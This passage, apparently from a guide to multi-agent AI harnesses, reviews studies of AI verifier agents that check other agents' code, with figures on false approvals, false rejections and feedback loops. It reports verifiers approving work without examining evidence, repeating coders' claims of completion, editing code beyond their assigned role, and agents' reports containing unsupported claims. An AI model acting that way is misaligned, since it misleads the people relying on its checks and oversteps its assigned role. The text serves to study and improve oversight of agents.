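Several harnesses include some kind of verifier. Claude Code has a built-in agent for running tests, and OpenHands can have a model judge the record after each run and decide whether to send the agent back to work or stop. Evidence on how well such judges perform is discouraging.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave planning, coding and verification to separate agents. The verifier could read the full requirements and the coder's evidence. When it gave a verdict, it approved 49% of the submissions that failed the benchmark's tests and rejected fewer than 19% of the good ones. If missing verdicts count as refusals to approve, the approval rate for failing submissions falls to 22%. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

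Some of these verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the coder's claim that it was finished. Still others started editing the code themselves, so nobody was checking it any more. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when they were only told to stay in their role, compared with 72 times when access controls enforced that role, but the team's overall pass rate hardly changed.

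The error rates come from small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, that are now well behind the best. But *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found a similar weakness in much stronger models. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

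A measure called Youden's *J* combines the two kinds of error:

*J* = (share of wrong work rejected) − (share of correct work rejected)

*J* is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin flip. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. Suppose a parent receives 100 pieces of work, 20 of them wrong, and a verifier rejects three of the wrong pieces and four of the 80 correct ones. Its *J* is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. It approves 93 pieces, of which 17 are wrong, so an approved piece still has about an 18% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% before the check.

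The test was hard because an agent had already submitted each wrong piece as finished, so the test left out the mistakes that agents catch by themselves. But a parent sees mistakes filtered in much the same way, since children also tend to report back when their own checks pass.

Asking a verifier to write a test program instead of giving an opinion can produce the opposite error, rejecting correct work. *Veritas* (2026) compares programs that agents wrote to check 33 command-line tasks. The programs accepted only 30% to 52% of the official solutions, partly because some never produced a verdict, but they rejected most of the deliberately broken ones.

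These findings are compatible with Cognition's experience that a fresh reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, because the parent can confirm a named bug by running the code but has nothing to check in a bare "approved". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that a verifier state what it checked and where, separately from how confident it is. A harness could go further and reject any approval from a verifier that ran no commands.

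Models check reports much better when they compare them with the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report for evidence in the agent's earlier steps. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model, given the same records and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The detector had some advantage because the same researchers produced its instructions and the correct answers. Even so, a harness that keeps each child's full record could run a similar check before the parent reads the report. The check would show whether the child did what it claimed, but not whether its answer was right.

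Doing the job twice can also provide an independent check. When Hickey dragged the colour saturation to zero in the drawing program and back up, the Python and Rust versions lost the original hue, while the OCaml and Swift versions kept it. This difference revealed a gap in the specification within an hour of testing. Repeating the work roughly doubles the cost, and two children that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so this method is best kept for results that are both important and hard to test.

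### Sending mistakes back

A check is most useful before another child starts building on the result. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each starting from the code the previous one had left. When that code contained an undetected mistake, the next request failed 9 to 19 points more often than when it started from the original developers' correct code. If the agent repaired the mistake first, the next request did as well as if nothing had gone wrong.

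The agents could often fix their mistakes once somebody outside told them the work was wrong. Telling them once that verification had failed, then allowing one attempt at a fix, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The attempts sometimes broke other things, and more than half of the mistakes remained. Naming the failing test worked better. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one round with the test named achieved about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work was wrong. Cuadron and Gupta therefore recommend sending a verifier's findings straight to the sub-agent that did the work. A parent that shortens "the Tokyo test printed Monday instead of Tuesday" to "the date is still wrong" removes the most useful details.

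False alarms did little harm unless they were frequent. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately told agents that correct work had failed, about 98% of the needless repairs left it working. Rejecting one correct piece in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of checking.
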